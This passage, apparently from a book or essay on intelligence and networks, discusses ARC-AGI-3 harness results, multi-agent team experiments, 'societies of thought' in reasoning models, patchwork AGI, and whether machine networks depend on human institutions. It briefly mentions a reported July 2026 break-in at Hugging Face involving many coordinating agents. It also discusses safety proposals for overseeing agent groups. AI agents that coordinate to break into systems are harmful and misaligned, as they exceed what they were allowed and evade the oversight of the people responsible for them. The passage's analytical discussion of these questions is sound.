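It is less clear which part of the better memory helped Gemini on the four ARC games. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised its average score from 9.2 to 63.1. When Lencevicius then removed a sentence inviting the model to keep notes, the score fell to 36.3. Keeping the private reasoning as well raised it to 71.8. Each figure comes from one run per game, and two runs of the standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18, so luck could easily explain part of the differences between the steps.

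Some harnesses also provide tools that do part of the task. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes one that saves the full history of a game and lets the model write programs to search it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports using this approach with Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 programs for the 25 public games. ARC Prize's official score for Opus 5 was 30.16 per cent. The 99.95 per cent is the developer's own figure, and the official score comes from different games, but the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain all of it.

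Here the model's surroundings do more than store information. Opus 5 wrote the programs, but an ordinary computer ran them and could search through thousands of moves without a mistake. The surveyor's theodolite similarly measures an angle far more accurately than she could by eye. ARC Prize therefore treats such scores as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and points out that its human testers could not run programs.

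The same tools help some models much more than others. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a harness that improves its own stored notes, skills and tools as it runs. On the public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with it and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2. This comparison is the control that Astra's result needed, though with different models. It again shows that the model matters a great deal.

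A large store of notes can also be of little use if the model can't get at the right one. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gave models the same puzzle tasks again after some time, so they could save work by remembering what they had learned. One model wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness showed it only six notes at a time, selected before the next task was known. As a result, the model saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. This harness fails Clark and Chalmers's condition that Otto be able to get at his notes easily.

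### When more agents help

If one model can do so much better with the right support, several models working together might do better still. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They compared one agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together.
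- In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk among themselves.

The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and overall computing budget, so the experiment tested whether dividing up a fixed amount of work is better, not whether more computing helps. Unlike the studies of the *c* factor in human groups, it also compared groups directly with individuals.

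The table shows how much better or worse the teams did than a single agent. For example, a single agent succeeded at 34.9 per cent of the finance tasks and a centralised team at 63.1 per cent, a relative improvement of 81 per cent.

| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
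| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. The small differences in the software and typed-command tasks are weak evidence, because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

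A convincing explanation for the large differences is that financial analysis divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third considers the effect on its operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget has to go through these sources one at a time and covers them less thoroughly.

Making an object in Minecraft is different, because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite in place and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent find the recipe, another check which materials were available, and a third make the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the materials. Messages between the agents also used computing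 power that could have gone to the task.

A team of agents loses information when one agent can pass on only part of its information to the others, much as the standard ARC harness loses a model's earlier reasoning. Teams gain when the benefit of broader coverage outweighs this loss.

Kim and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. In their results, however, decentralised teams did slightly better at office work, although single agents already succeeded at 62.9 per cent of it. Their predictive formula picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of combinations not used to fit it. But it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in success, and a much simpler formula, based on the model's ability and the number of tools and agents, explains 36 per cent. Their detailed measures of teamwork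 therefore add very little to the prediction.

They also report that independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2, while centralised teams multiplied them by 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination mistakes. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. Having someone check the work probably helps, but much less than the larger figures suggest.

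The teams had at most four agents and used models from 2025. Later models with better memories may lose less when they share work, or may do so well alone that they have less need to share it. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined larger teams that built web applications. The computing used per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and rose in larger teams because of the computing needed for coordination. This finding is about computing use, not the quality of the applications, but it is another sign that a network doesn't keep improving just because it grows.

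### A debate inside one model

The teams of agents in Kim and colleagues' study lost information because each agent had its own record of the task. A single model could avoid this by arguing the different sides itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that when models reason at length before answering, their reasoning comes to resemble a conversation between people with different points of view, which the paper calls a "society of thought".

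A model working out the height of a hill might write an answer of 58 metres, then a question about whether the angle was measured from the ground or from eye level, then an objection that the instrument stood on a tripod, and finally a corrected figure. We could easily rewrite this passage as a conversation between two surveyors.

The paper reports two tests of the idea. In the first, researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, yet the models' reasoning became more conversational. In the second, they first trained some models on reasoning written as a conversation and others on reasoning written as a monologue. The models trained on conversations then improved faster.

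The second experiment suggests that the conversational form helps. It is stronger evidence than the first, because a habit can become more common during training without causing the answers to improve. The form may help by making a model raise objections it would otherwise skip.

None of this shows that several minds are at work in the model. One novelist can write a quarrel between two characters, and a student checking her homework may ask and answer her own questions. The models also learned to write from text that includes many real arguments, so they may have picked up the form there and kept it because it was useful.

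The finding fits the learning claim well, since it suggests that a habit that began between people can become part of how one system thinks. It counts somewhat against the idea that such a habit must remain a property of the group, because a model that can achieve what a debate does on its own doesn't need other debaters.

### General ability spread over many agents

Several writers expect advanced AI to take the form of a network. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas write, "No mind is an island." They believe an intelligence explosion has already begun in the debates inside reasoning models, in people who work closely with AI, and in groups of agents that copy themselves and collaborate.

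That use of "intelligence explosion" is much broader than Good's, which required machines to repeatedly design better machines, and a model that argues with itself does not do this. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the paper on societies of thought, so it is not independent support for their position.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level AI might first appear in a group of agents with different skills, even though no single agent has general ability. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. For example, one agent might read contracts, another write software, a third keep accounts, and a fourth choose which of the others to use. Together they might be able to run a small company, although each would fail at most of the work by itself.

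If so, testing the agents one at a time would miss what they can do together. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety research to cover groups as well as single systems. They propose letting agents deal with one another in controlled markets, with auditable records, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight.

Kim and colleagues' results are only limited evidence about this hypothesis. In finance, teams did better than single agents, but they had the same tools as the single agents, while a patchwork would depend on agents with different abilities. The Minecraft results show that a patchwork would also have to divide its work sensibly, and that might be the hardest skill to find among specialists.

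AI systems can also learn from one another. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, discusses this possibility along with copying. Copying works only between systems of the same kind, but a model can teach a different kind of model in writing. The software company Agno reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 with notes written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Agno was promoting its own product, and notes about a game can give away the solution. Even so, the example resembles the learning claim about people, with one model teaching another.

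METR's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that large numbers of agents can also coordinate when they are not in an experiment on teamwork.

The philosopher Susan Schneider goes further in her Global Brain Argument, suggesting that people and AI systems are becoming parts of one larger, brain-like network. This is the ownership claim on the largest scale. Whether such a network would have a mind is as hard to settle as whether the United States has one. Its abilities are easier to study, because we can compare what people and machines achieve together with what either achieves alone.

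These positions weaken the network view as an argument against strong AI. If the ownership claim is right, a patchwork of limited agents could count as human-level AI even if no single machine in it did. Someone who rejects the claim might call the patchwork only a collection of clever tools, but it could do the same work under either description.

The network view therefore gives us a reason to look for strong AI in groups of machines, tested along with their tools and records, and to give less weight to a single model's score. Nothing in it suggests that such groups must remain below the human level. It also doesn't help with strong AI in Searle's sense, because agents that pass messages to one another raise the same question about understanding as the man with his rule book in the Chinese room.

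### Do networks of machines still need human institutions?

A defender of the network view can reply that these machines would join our network rather than form their own. The patchwork company would need customers, a bank account and courts to enforce its contracts. People would supply its electricity and chips, and would probably decide its purpose. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas themselves say that what matters now is whether we build the right "social infrastructure".

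This is a largely correct description of AI in 2026. People designed Kim and colleagues' teams, set their tasks and decided which answers were right. Even in ARC-AGI-3, which gives a model no instructions, people built the games. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A player can tell when it has finished a level, but it is much harder to tell whether a contract is fair or a new medicine is worth its side effects. We have courts, regulators and scientific journals partly because individuals can't reliably settle such questions alone.

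However, machines can already do some of the work of an institution. In the centralised teams, the agent that assigned tasks and checked the results was a language model. Of the arrangements tested, this one did best on finance tasks and worst on tasks that used typed commands. Machine managers are therefore far from reliable, though human managers don't suit every task either. A group of agents could also try several ways of organising itself and keep the one that worked, at least where it could measure success.

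Other kinds of dependence are harder to remove. A machine can write a contract but can't make a court enforce it, and it can recommend a medicine but can't approve it for sale. Courts and regulators have these powers because people recognise their authority, and machines wouldn't gain them just by becoming more capable. This could slow a network of machines a great deal, as we would expect from Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. But the limit would depend on what people allow machines to do, and people could relax it if they came to trust the machines or wanted what they offered.
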